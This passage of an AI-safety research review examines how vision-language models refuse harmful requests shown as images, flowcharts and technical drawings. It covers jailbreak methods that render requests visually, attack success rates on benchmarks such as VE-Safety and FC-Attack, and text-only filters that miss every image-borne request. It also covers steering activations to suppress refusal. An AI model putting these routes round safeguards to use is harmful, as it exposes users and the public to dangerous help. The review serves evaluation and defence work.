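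The models often read the instructions that they didn't carry out. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could read the page images well enough to copy out 91 per cent of the instructions to add a marker, but it obeyed only 38 per cent. It obeyed all of them on the same pages when the user gave it permission to follow such instructions. Liu and colleagues also replaced Qwen's page images with transcripts made by text-recognition software. Qwen carried out 41.8 per cent of the instructions in the transcripts, despite transcription errors, compared with 1.11 per cent in the images, a difference too large for poor reading to explain.

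An experiment on Qwen's internals suggests that the model stores typed instructions differently from instructions in page images. Liu and colleagues blocked the rest of the model from attending to the tokens at the instruction's position. With typed documents, Qwen then stopped adding markers. With page images, the rate at which it added them fell only from 53 to 47 per cent, because the vision encoder had already spread the instruction across other visual tokens on the page. In Larkin and Simon's theory, a diagram helps because a reader finds related information by looking at one place. If a vision encoder spreads the contents of one place over the whole page, position may not help a model find information in the same way.

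The document tests also suggest another explanation for the drop in *MMJailBench*. Some models may treat words in an image as material to describe or discuss, and so be less likely to follow them as instructions. They would then give fewer harmful answers to rendered requests without being any better at recognising harm. Researchers could check this by rendering harmless instructions as well as harmful ones. If a model followed both less often when they were rendered, the image would be making it less likely to follow instructions in general, and its refusal rate might not have changed.

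## How an image changes a model's decision to refuse

A request drawn as a flowchart always includes an image, and even a blank image can change how readily a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* measured this effect in 17 open-weight models from nine families. Five of the models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, and the study tested those both ways, for a total of 22 settings.

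Each setting received 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as a question about inventing an online persona for a prank. None of the requests mentions an image. The models answered each request as text alone and again with a plain white picture attached, and an AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The picture clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser.

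### Separation and threshold

The study analyses the answers with signal detection theory, a standard way to describe yes-or-no decisions. The theory assumes that requests vary in how harmful they seem to the model, and that the model refuses any request whose apparent harmfulness is above its refusal threshold. Harmful requests seem more harmful on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap.

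Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The separation d′ and the threshold c are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A larger d′ means the model's refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means it refuses more of both. The shift caused by an image is c for text alone minus c with the image, so a positive shift means the image made the model stricter.

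Qwen3-VL-2B had one of the largest shifts. The z values below include the study's small correction for rates near 0 or 100 per cent.

| Qwen3-VL-2B | Harmful refused | z(H) | Harmless refused | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 90.1% | 1.28 | 40.0% | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.52 |
| With a blank image | 96.8% | 1.84 | 74.1% | 0.65 | 1.19 | −1.25 |

The shift is −0.52 − (−1.25), or +0.73, and separation fell by 0.34. The picture raised refusals of harmful requests by about 7 points, but it also made the model refuse almost three quarters of the harmless ones. Someone who tested only the harmful requests might have concluded that the picture made the model safer.

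### Why harmful requests alone are not enough

Rearranging the two formulas gives

z(H) = ½ · d′ − c

A test that uses only harmful requests measures only how often the model refuses them (the hit rate, H). H could fall because the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (a smaller d′) or because it needs stronger signs of harm before it refuses (a higher c), and this test alone isn't enough to tell which.

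Two models in the study show how different the causes can be. The blank image roughly halved refusals of harmful requests in both.

| Model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Threshold shift | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8 → 29.3 | 20.9 → 4.8 | −0.85 | +0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2 → 23.8 | 3.6 → 4.2 | −0.29 | −0.75 |

The LLaVA model distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as before but refused far fewer of both. Pixtral refused about as few harmless requests as before, so most of its change was that it distinguished the two kinds less well.

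More of the settings resembled LLaVA. Refusals changed clearly on both sets of requests in 14 settings, and in all 14 they moved in the same direction. Separation showed no clear change in 11 of the 22 settings, fell in 8 and rose in 3. The formulas assume that harmful and harmless requests are equally spread out, which may not be true, but the finding about the 14 settings doesn't depend on the formulas.

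Typed instructions have a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same formulas to 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's request. The type of prompt explained 29 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in the threshold, compared with only 8 per cent for separation. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering. The results for the three commercial models are rough, because each rests on only 28 to 30 requests.

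In *FC-Attack*, both the framing text and the added picture could therefore have moved the threshold.

### Photographs and filler text

The effect depends much more on whether a picture is present than on what it shows. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* repeated the test with one ordinary photograph, the same for every request, and then with twenty photographs in rotation. Across the 22 settings, the shifts correlated with those from the blank image at 0.97 for the single photograph and 0.93 for the rotation. In 11 of the 12 settings where the researchers could shrink the image, the smallest version still produced at least 77 per cent of the original shift.

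An image also makes the input longer, which could itself affect refusal. To check this, the researchers replaced the image with neutral filler text with the same number of tokens. They had results for 15 settings in which the blank image had a clear effect. In nine of these, the filler moved the threshold much less than the image did, and in two it moved the threshold in the opposite direction. In the other four, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image did or further, so length could explain the image's effect there.

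The study does not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. Architecture alone can't be the reason, because the shift was +0.52 for the standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B and −0.54 for the version trained to reason before answering. Two training variants of LLaVA-1.5-7B also moved in opposite directions. Differences in later training are a more likely explanation, but nobody has yet varied that training to test this.

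### What flowchart studies miss without a blank image

With R for the refusal rate, the drop from a typed request to a flowchart has two parts:

R(typed) − R(flowchart) = [R(typed) − R(typed with blank)] + [R(typed with blank) − R(flowchart)]

The first bracket is the effect of attaching any picture. Only the second bracket can be due to the drawing, and it also includes the effects of framing and the image channel.

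Without a blank-image condition, a study can overstate or understate a diagram's effect on refusals. MiMo-VL-7B, with its reasoning mode off, refused 93.9 per cent of harmful requests as text and 69.6 per cent with a blank image. If it refused 60 per cent of the same requests as flowcharts, a study without the blank condition would report a drop of 34 points, although a blank image alone would have produced 24 of them. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose by about 7 points with a blank image. If it refused 90 per cent of flowcharts, about the same as its rate for text, the drawing would seem to have no effect, although it would have cancelled that rise.

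*FC-Attack* did not test blank images. The mere presence of a picture probably can't explain its largest result, Qwen2-VL's rise from 0 to 84 per cent harmful answers, because refusals of harmful requests fell by at most 32.5 points in the tests that did use blank images. Those tests, however, covered different models and did not score how harmful the answers were. The presence of a picture could reasonably explain smaller effects, such as GPT-4o's rise from 0 to 8 per cent with a single drawing.

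*MMJailBench* included a blank picture, and the average success rate barely changed. But an average over many models can hide large shifts in opposite directions.

### The activation-shift account

Researchers have also looked for the cause in models' activations, the vectors of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. Most studies of refusal examine the activation at the last token of the input, because the model begins its answer from there.

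Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, proposed that adding an image makes a harmful request look safer to the model. They compared requests that included an image with text versions in which a caption replaced the image. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the activations of two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The classifiers were right about 90 per cent of the time for the text versions and 65 per cent for requests with images. A classifier trained on the text versions misclassified about 70 per cent of the harmful requests with images as safe.

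They then measured the direction in which images moved the activations. They defined the "safe" direction as the average activation for harmless text minus the average for harmful text, and the image's effect as the average activation with an image minus the average for the text version. The cosine of the angle between these two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, was above 0.7 for requests that got harmful answers and below 0.2 for requests that did not. Blank images also moved activations toward "safe".

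Their method, ShiftDC, removes this part of the shift while the model runs. If x is the activation for a request with an image and m is now the shift for that request, the corrected activation is

x − [(m · s) / |s|²] · s

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the attack success rate for images of harmful text from 69.3 to 39.7 per cent. The drop is some evidence that the shift causes harmful answers rather than just accompanying them, although the study counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

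The account implies that images make models more permissive and worse at recognising harm. Later work supports the idea of a shift but contradicts both implications in at least some models.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argued that models recognise the harm but fail to refuse. They objected that earlier tests had moved the harmful part of the request from the text into the picture, because the rewording could itself have lowered refusals and pictures convey concepts like fraud poorly. They kept the typed request plainly harmful and added an image. In three older models, the activations fell into three distinct groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality.

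To test for a causal link, the researchers took harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and pushed the model's activations toward those for requests it had answered. It then answered 68 to 80 per cent of the requests it had refused, depending on the dataset and the strength of the push. The warnings are weaker evidence, because a model can add a stock caution without weighing the harm. But the main idea fits the result for LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, which refused less often when given a blank image, while its separation stayed the same.

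In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) found that harmless and harmful images move activations in similar directions. Across five models at three layers each, the cosine similarity of the two average shifts ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. They suggest that the shift mostly records that an image is present. When they subtracted the average shift for harmless images at one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 16 to 62 per cent. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect.

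These gains depend heavily on the definition of a refusal. Yin and colleagues identified refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of an answer. With an AI judge that also counted softer refusals, the average gain across all 15 combinations of model and layer was 8 points instead of 41. They also tested only requests that the models had refused as text, so they could not have detected whether an image makes a model stricter.

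D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that both safe and unsafe pictures moved Gemma 3 4B's activations toward refusal, the opposite of what ShiftDC's account predicts. After they subtracted the average activation for plain coloured images, unsafe pictures lay closer to refusal and safe ones closer to acceptance. The activations therefore still contained information about harm, but the much larger effect of having any image had obscured it.

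A blank image made some models stricter, including the larger Gemma 3 12B, which shifted by +0.69. ShiftDC's account may be right about the LLaVA family, but it does not apply to vision-language models in general.

### Where the blank image acts

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* includes four tests of where in the process the image has its effect.

One test places the image after the request. Because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, the activations at the request's tokens are then exactly the same as with text alone. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order, and those shifts can't have come from the image changing how the model first processed the request.

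In another test, the researchers left the image in the input but stopped all later tokens from attending to it. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

| Model and requests | Text alone | Blank image | Image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed, harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
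| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |

Blocking moved refusals back toward their text-only level in all four models, whether the image had made them stricter or looser. The result for a fifth model, Kimi-VL, was too uncertain to count. On harmless requests, MiMo-VL's refusal rate with blocking was about 10 points above its text-only rate, perhaps because the image still shifts the positions of later tokens, or because the block has side effects.

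The researchers also measured a refusal signal at the last input token, along a direction that earlier work on text models had linked to refusing. They used the change in this signal to predict how much refusals of harmless requests should change. The prediction accounted for 56 per cent of the rise in refusals in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81 per cent of the fall in LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean. In MiMo-VL, it had the correct sign but was about twice the actual change. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed, refusals changed even though the signal barely did.

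In the last test, the researchers calculated the average change that a blank image made to Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the last input token. Adding this change to the activations for 100 harmless requests with no image raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it when the same requests had an image lowered them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The change at this one position therefore accounted for about half of the image's effect.

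These tests suggest that a blank image affects the model late, when it decides whether to answer. They don't show whether the model's assessment of harm also changes at that stage. A flowchart is a more complicated case because it contains the request, which the model has to read from the image before it can judge it.

### Neurons that drive refusal

Li and colleagues took a different approach in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looking for the individual parts of a model that make it refuse. They studied ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A neuron, in their sense, is a single number that the model computes at a particular place in a layer. Their search has three stages:

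1. They compare activations for harmful requests that the model refused with those for harmless requests that it answered. This reduces about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates.
2. They replace a candidate's value with its average on harmless requests and check whether the model becomes less likely to begin with a refusal. The drop has to stand out from the drops for 300 control neurons.
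3. They disable the neurons found so far and search again, three rounds in all, because other neurons can take over when the main ones are off.

Li and colleagues found between 48 and 130 neurons per model for text. They ran the same search on harmful pictures, pairing each with the same neutral typed question asking for the steps of the activity shown. They found between 0 and 9 neurons, even though they searched more parts of the model.

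Disabling the text neurons lowered refusals of typed harmful requests by 43 points on average, though the drop ranged from 8 to 87 points. Disabling the image neurons changed these refusals by about 1 point. When the harmful content was only in a picture, disabling the text neurons lowered refusals by 20 points on average, while disabling the image neurons had no consistent effect. Models therefore seem to refuse harmful pictures partly through the same neurons they use for text.

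The figures have some limits. In a few models, disabling the text neurons mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and left the decision to refuse largely intact. One of the two zeros for images is also uninformative, because that model refused only 6 per cent of the harmful pictures to begin with.

Li and colleagues also removed directions from the activations, starting with those that best separate harmful from harmless inputs. They conclude that safety for text occupies about 5 directions and safety for images at least 50. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 5 text directions lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing 50 lowered them by 6. For images, the drop grew from 33 to 53 points.

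This contrast is weaker than it looks, because removing random directions from the image activations also lowered refusals, by 11 points for 5 directions and 25 points for 50. After subtracting those drops, the image effect was 22 points with 5 directions and 28 points with 50, so most of it was already present with 5. The text effect was too small to show much about how many directions matter. The neuron counts are stronger evidence that models handle the two kinds of input differently.

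### Harmful words and harmful pictures

Li and colleagues built the VISAFE-EVAL benchmark to compare refusals across inputs. It combines 472 harmful intents with three kinds of typed question and eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmful picture and an image of harmful text.

When the typed question was neutral, all ten models refused harmful text in an image more often than a harmful picture, with average refusal rates of 88 and 65 per cent. The gap was largest in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused 62 per cent of the text images and 10 per cent of the pictures. Li and colleagues infer that once a model reads the words in an image, its text safety mechanism takes over.

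Another explanation is that the words are more explicit than the image. A written request for help committing fraud states an intent that a picture of someone at a computer may not show. The result still matters for diagrams because flowchart labels are usually explicit too.

### How far the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues conclude that whether a model refuses "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* quotes this conclusion and calls it incorrect. The two studies' blank-image results disagree much less than those statements suggest.

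In VISAFE-EVAL, refusals depended far more on the typed request than on whether a blank image was attached. Adding a blank image to harmful requests changed the refusal rate by at most 10 points, and by less than 4 points in seven of the ten models. Keeping the blank image but replacing the harmful request with a harmless one changed the rate by 71 to 96 points.

The same is true in the study that disputes the claim, though by a smaller margin. In all 22 settings, the difference in refusals between harmful and harmless text was larger than any change from the blank image. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the difference was 50 points, and the image changed refusals by at most 34 points.

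The image seems less important in VISAFE-EVAL mainly because of how Li and colleagues chose the requests. They kept a harmful intent only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as text, and they drew the harmless requests from a set that models almost always answered. Most refusal rates therefore started close to 100 or 0 per cent, where a change in the threshold has little effect on the rate. A shift of +0.73 would raise a refusal rate of 97.7 per cent to 99.7 per cent, but it would raise a rate of 40 per cent to about 68 per cent. The other study used harmless requests that sound risky, many of which are near the threshold.

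If this explanation is right, the two sets of results should agree once both are expressed as threshold shifts. Three models appear in both studies and have no reasoning mode to complicate the comparison. Applying the formulas to VISAFE-EVAL's published rates gives these approximate shifts:

| Model | Blank-image study | VISAFE-EVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.5 | +0.4 |
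| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The studies found similar shifts despite using different requests and judges. Li and colleagues are right that the typed request matters most, and they limit their conclusion to requests that models reliably refuse. But for borderline requests, a blank picture can change the answer in a large share of cases, so they are wrong if "not the image" means that an image makes no real difference.

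### What each account predicts for diagrams

Neither study tested diagrams. Their accounts nevertheless make different predictions about a flowchart whose labels the model can read.

| Account | Harmful flowchart | Harmless flowchart on a risky-sounding topic |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety mechanism (Li and colleagues) | Refusals stay close to those for the same words typed | Refusals depend on how alarming the labels sound |
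| Moved threshold (blank-image study) | Refusals rise in some models and fall in others | Refusals move in the same direction as for harmful flowcharts |
| Activation shift (ShiftDC) | Refusals fall | The model tells these apart from harmful flowcharts less well |

The two 2026 studies give compatible accounts. A model could recognise harm from the words in the labels and also have a different threshold for refusing because an image is present. If so, the change in a particular model's refusals when it is shown a blank image would be a reasonable first guess at the change a flowchart causes.

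In *FC-Attack*, four of the seven models gave many harmful answers to labelled flowcharts. This seems to contradict the idea that readable labels trigger refusal, but the framing text that accompanied the flowcharts could explain the harmful answers. A fair test would pair each flowchart with a neutral question and include harmless flowcharts.

None of these accounts depends on the arrows, so if they are right, a picture of the same labels in a plain list should affect refusals about as much as the flowchart does. If models given the same typed question refused clearly less often with the flowchart than with the list, the drawn structure would be a more plausible cause.

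## Technical drawings that hold information a description lacks

Researchers can type out all of a flowchart's labels and links, so they can give a model the same procedure as text and as a drawing. Technical drawings don't allow such a clean comparison. A floor plan shows the size, shape and position of every room, and a schematic can show how dozens of parts fit together. A short description of either leaves most of this out. If a model gives more harmful help when shown the drawing than when given the description, that may simply be because the drawing contains more information.

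### Visual exclusivity

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, named this situation visual exclusivity and defined it as a case where the harmful goal depends on reasoning about what the picture shows, such as how the parts connect. They contrast it with images that only carry words, where text-recognition software could recover the whole request. Most of the flowcharts in *FC-Attack* are probably images of this second kind.

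A case consists of an image I, a typed request q and a harmful goal. Let J be 1 if an answer achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let E stand for the average over attempts. The case must meet three conditions:

1. Text alone is insufficient. A text-only model fails with the request and with any rewording of it, q′:

   E[J(text model given q′)] ≈ 0

2. The image is sufficient. A capable vision-language model can achieve the goal, possibly over several turns:

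   E[J(vision-language model given I and q)] ≫ 0

3. A description cannot replace the image. The text-only model still fails when it also gets D(I), a description of the image or the text extracted from it:

   E[J(text model given q′ and D(I))] ≈ 0

Zhang and colleagues limit D(I) to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words.

Flat-pack furniture is a harmless example. *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (2026) notes that IKEA's manuals consist mostly of drawings, with little or no text. Suppose someone photographs the drawing for a bookcase and types "How do I put this together?" A model can only give general advice without the picture, but with it the model may see that the grooved edges face inward and that the back panel slides in before the top goes on. A description such as "two sides, a top, a base, three shelves and a back panel" lists the parts but leaves out where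 the grooves are.

Even naming the parts can be hard. *Flat-Pack Bench* (2026), a set of questions about furniture assembly videos, marks parts in the images because a phrase like "top railing" can be ambiguous when the furniture is symmetrical. Such a phrase may also lead a model to answer from its general knowledge of furniture.

The third condition is the hardest to establish. Zhang and colleagues accept labelled schematics if the goal depends on relations between the parts, because reading the labels would not be enough. But a description can state relations too, as the typed list of links did for the tea example. So a wiring diagram in which only the connections matter may be closer to a flowchart than to a floor plan.

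### The VE-Safety benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built the VE-Safety benchmark from 440 cases in 15 categories, based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. The images come from public internet sources and include schematics, floor plans, chemical formulas and medical images. Human reviewers removed cases that a model could solve just by reading words in the picture. Three annotators then checked 100 of the remaining cases and all agreed that 96 met the definition.

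In the plain-request test, each model received the image and the harmful request directly. The table shows the results for the 320 test cases, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 87 | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 43 | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 8.4% |
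| GPT-4o | 16 | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ by only four answers, which could easily be chance. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. A multi-turn method in the same study raised the rates for all eight, so an inability to read the drawings probably doesn't explain every failure.

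Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no harmful answers to the typed requests alone, and the rate rose to 8.4 per cent when the images were included. This rise isn't evidence that the drawings weakened refusal. The typed requests lack the information needed to achieve the goal, so their success rate would be close to zero even if the model never refused. In a study of flowcharts, the same rise might suggest weakened refusal.

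### Whether a longer description would be enough

Without a length limit, hardly any drawing would meet the third condition, because text can encode a whole drawing. An SVG file, for example, is text that lists a drawing's shapes and labels with their coordinates, and a web browser can redraw the picture from it. Lee and Sarvghad (2025), in *SVG Decomposition for Enhancing Large Multimodal Models Visualization Comprehension*, gave models the same 75 floor plans as images and as SVG code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

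| Task | GPT-4o, image | GPT-4o, code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, image | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count rooms, simpler plans | 85 | 100 | 95 | 75 |
| Count rooms, more complex plans | 75 | 79 | 61 | 68 |
| Find a route, simpler plans | 74.1 | 63.9 | 61.2 | 58.5 |
| Find a route, more complex plans | 62.1 | 61.1 | 54.7 | 71.6 |

Neither format was consistently better for these two models. A third, Llama 3.2 11B, never counted the rooms correctly from the code. The code and the image may therefore contain the same information without being equally easy for a model to use.

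SVG code for a floor plan probably takes far more than 512 tokens, but more compact formats exist. *HomeWorld* (2026) describes one that records rooms, doors and windows as structured text, which software can convert back into a conventional plan.

Whether 512 tokens are enough depends on what the goal requires. The 102 pieces of furniture in *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* have 754 parts and 1,131 connections, an average of about 7 parts and 11 connections each. A list of 11 connections fits easily within the limit, but adding the position, angle and screw holes for each one would take many more tokens.

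In *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 describe 132 assembly steps from IKEA drawings. The descriptions covered the parts, action, orientation, arrow direction and four other features. All but five descriptions matched the dataset's records of the parts and connections.

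When Liu and colleagues replaced the drawings with these descriptions, all 17 open models became better at putting three steps in order, by 23.6 percentage points on average. That test had only 65 questions. However, average accuracy at matching a video to the correct assembly step fell by 5.1 points. The descriptions conveyed the order of the work better than the drawings did, but they may have left out visual details that help a model recognise a step.

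Whether a drawing meets the third condition can therefore depend on the goal. The text was a better source than the picture for ordering the steps, even though the original manuals had no words.

Other tests also show that captions lose some information. In *CaptionQA* (2025), strong commercial models did about 9 to 16 per cent worse when they answered questions from their own captions instead of the images. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested risks that depend on small visual details. Replacing the images with captions improved safety results only slightly for one model and not at all for two others, because the captions often missed those details.

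A caption may also be poor because the model that wrote it is bad at describing diagrams. *Enginuity* (2026) found that leading models could locate most of the components in engineering diagrams but described them much less accurately. A better description of the same length might therefore have held more of the content.

Zhang and colleagues tested the third condition by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a caption for each image, then giving the same model the caption in place of the image. They report that the captions didn't produce harmful answers, and conclude that captions can't convey the necessary spatial detail. But the same result could also have occurred because the safety-trained model left details out of the caption on purpose, or understood the caption and refused to help.

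This model also gave harmful answers to only 8.4 per cent of plain requests when it had the image, so even a perfect caption might have produced few successes. But if captions had worked as well as images, about 37 of the 440 cases should have succeeded, and fewer did. The captions may have lacked detail, or they may have made the harm easier to recognise by stating it in words. The second explanation would fit the results of VISAFE-EVAL, where models refused harmful text in an image more often than harmful pictures.

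Harmless drawings would allow a cleaner test, because a model has no reason to refuse questions about them. Researchers could lengthen the descriptions until the model answered as accurately from them as from the drawings. If accuracy levelled off well below that point, the case that drawings hold information that a description can't convey would be much stronger.

### Refusal or failure to read

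As with flowcharts, a low attack success rate can come from refusal or from misreading. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer "safe by design" if the model recognises the danger and responds to it, and "safe by accident" if it is safe only because the model missed the danger. Röttger and colleagues tested models from 2024 with requests whose danger depended on combining text and image. On average, 28.5 per cent of the open models' answers were safe by accident. They warn that such models could become unsafe if slightly more capable.

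The VE-Safety results only partly separate refusal from misreading. Zhang and colleagues chart refusal rates for Qwen3-VL-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not for the other six models, so readers can't tell how many of GPT-5's 318 unsuccessful answers were refusals. They analyze failures for the multi-turn method, not for plain requests. They describe refusal as the most common failure and misidentified objects as another, but don't give counts. They also note that models sometimes misread an image and refused anyway.

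Models often misread harmless technical drawings, as they do flowcharts. In *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026), the best of ten models, Gemini 3 Pro, counted the doors correctly on only 39 per cent of 120 floor plans. In *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 11 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.7 per cent on engineering drawings. Mistakes about how parts of the drawing relate to each other made up 47.3 per cent of a sample of errors, and visual exclusivity depends on those relations.

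A model that misreads an image usually gives a useless answer, but not always a safe one. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, had people score image recognition separately from safety. Across five models, 38 answers clearly misidentified the image. Of these, 25 were safe but useless, 9 were unsafe, and 4 were safe and useful.

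InternVL3-8B had the highest rate of recognition failures in that study, 22.5 per cent. It also gave the most harmful answers to plain requests in VE-Safety. If it misreads drawings as often as photographs, its success rate may understate how often it would comply if it read the drawings correctly.

The judge could have introduced errors in the other direction by accepting detailed steps that don't match the drawing. To count as a success in VE-Safety, an answer must give specific instructions based on the image, but the published instructions for the final judge provide only the harmful goal and the answer, not the image. *EviSafe* (2026) similarly criticizes most safety benchmarks for scoring the final answer without checking whether it rests on the relevant evidence.

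Noe and colleagues found that when a judge had no reference answer, showing it the image raised its agreement with human labels from 0.64 to 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.61 to 0.67 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with people on 400 conversations, none of which were plain requests, and the judge and the people agreed on whether the answer was actionable in 88.5 per cent of them.

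Researchers could check whether a model has read each drawing correctly by asking a harmless question that depends on the same relations as the harmful request. They could then calculate refusal rates only for the drawings it read correctly. *MMJailBench* made a similar correction for rendered text by excluding instructions that the model misunderstood.

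## Filters and training that cover diagrams

If models answer harmful flowcharts because their protections lack something, adding it should make them refuse. Tests of defences are therefore indirect evidence about the cause. But a defence can also work without addressing the cause. For example, telling a model to refuse anything doubtful would make attacks succeed less often, whatever had made them work. Checking whether the model also refuses more harmless requests helps to tell these cases apart.

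### Filters that receive only text

Developers can put a separate classifier, called a filter or guardrail, in front of a model to either block a request or pass it on unchanged. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested three filters on 100 harmful requests, giving each request once as typed text and once as a picture of the same text with a neutral typed placeholder. Neither version disguised the wording.

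| Filter | Accepts | Blocked when typed | Blocked when shown as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Text and images | 99 | 99 |

The test software removed the pictures first, so the two text-only filters received only the placeholder. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests shown as images, so their output was the same whatever the picture contained. When requests were typed, their output did vary with content. WildGuard blocked 13 per cent of ordinary harmless requests and 78 per cent of harmless ones that sounded risky, while Llama Guard blocked 1 per cent and 10 per cent of the same two groups.

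These were pictures of plain text, but the result for text-only filters must also hold for flowcharts, because those filters don't receive images.

In tests of commercial services, a service with a text-only filter may refuse a typed request but answer the same request as a drawing, even though the model itself treats the two alike. The gap would then come from the filter rather than from safety training. *PHANTOM*'s rates, for example, are for whole services, including any filters.

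### Separating the filter's refusals from the model's

Zhang, Guan and colleagues could tell the two apart because they ran the filters themselves. When a filter blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the answer and the model never receives the request. Each refusal therefore has only one source. They counted exact copies of the fixed message as the filter's refusals and used an AI judge to find the model's refusals among the remaining answers. Then

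filter's share = filter's refusals / (filter's refusals + model's refusals)

With requests shown as images and a text-only filter in place, the judge counted 91 of InternVL3-8B's 100 answers as refusals, but none of them came from the filter. With the filter that accepts images, the judge counted all 100 answers as refusals, and 99 came from the filter. The two setups therefore looked almost equally safe when judged by refusal counts alone.

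The difference was much more visible with Pixtral-12B, which answers many of these requests when it has no filter. Its attack success rate for images was 60 per cent without a filter, 59 and 61 per cent with the two text-only filters, and 2 per cent with the filter that accepts images.

The filter's share of the requests stopped also depends on what evaluators give it. In a test with typed requests in disguised wording, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter's share was 41 to 45 per cent. When the evaluators gave WildGuard the plain request behind each disguise, which no real filter would have, it blocked 98 and its share rose to 99 per cent. A study of flowcharts would make the same mistake if it gave the filter the typed steps used to make each drawing.

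The ECSO defence could test the image-channel explanation more directly. It has the model check whether its first answer was harmful and, if so, replaces the image with a caption and has the model answer again from text alone. If harmful flowcharts succeeded as images but failed as accurate captions, the image channel would be a plausible cause. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested ECSO only on disguised typed requests with an unrelated picture attached, so their results don't test this explanation. They found that ECSO's benefit on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 63 points to 3 when ECSO no longer received the plain request.

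### Defences tested on flowcharts

*FC-Attack* tested four defences against its flowcharts. Two of them detect harmful inputs. Llama Guard 3 Vision examines the text and image together, and JailGuard makes altered copies of the input and compares the model's answers to them. Each lowered the average attack success rate only a little, from 58.6 per cent to 51.7 per cent with Llama Guard and 51.4 per cent with JailGuard.

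A filter therefore needs more than access to the image. *FC-Attack* suggests that these methods handle visual content better than words inside pictures, but GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of 100 pictures of words. Either the flowcharts were harder to judge than plain text or Llama Guard was the weaker filter. Running both filters on both sets of images would show which.

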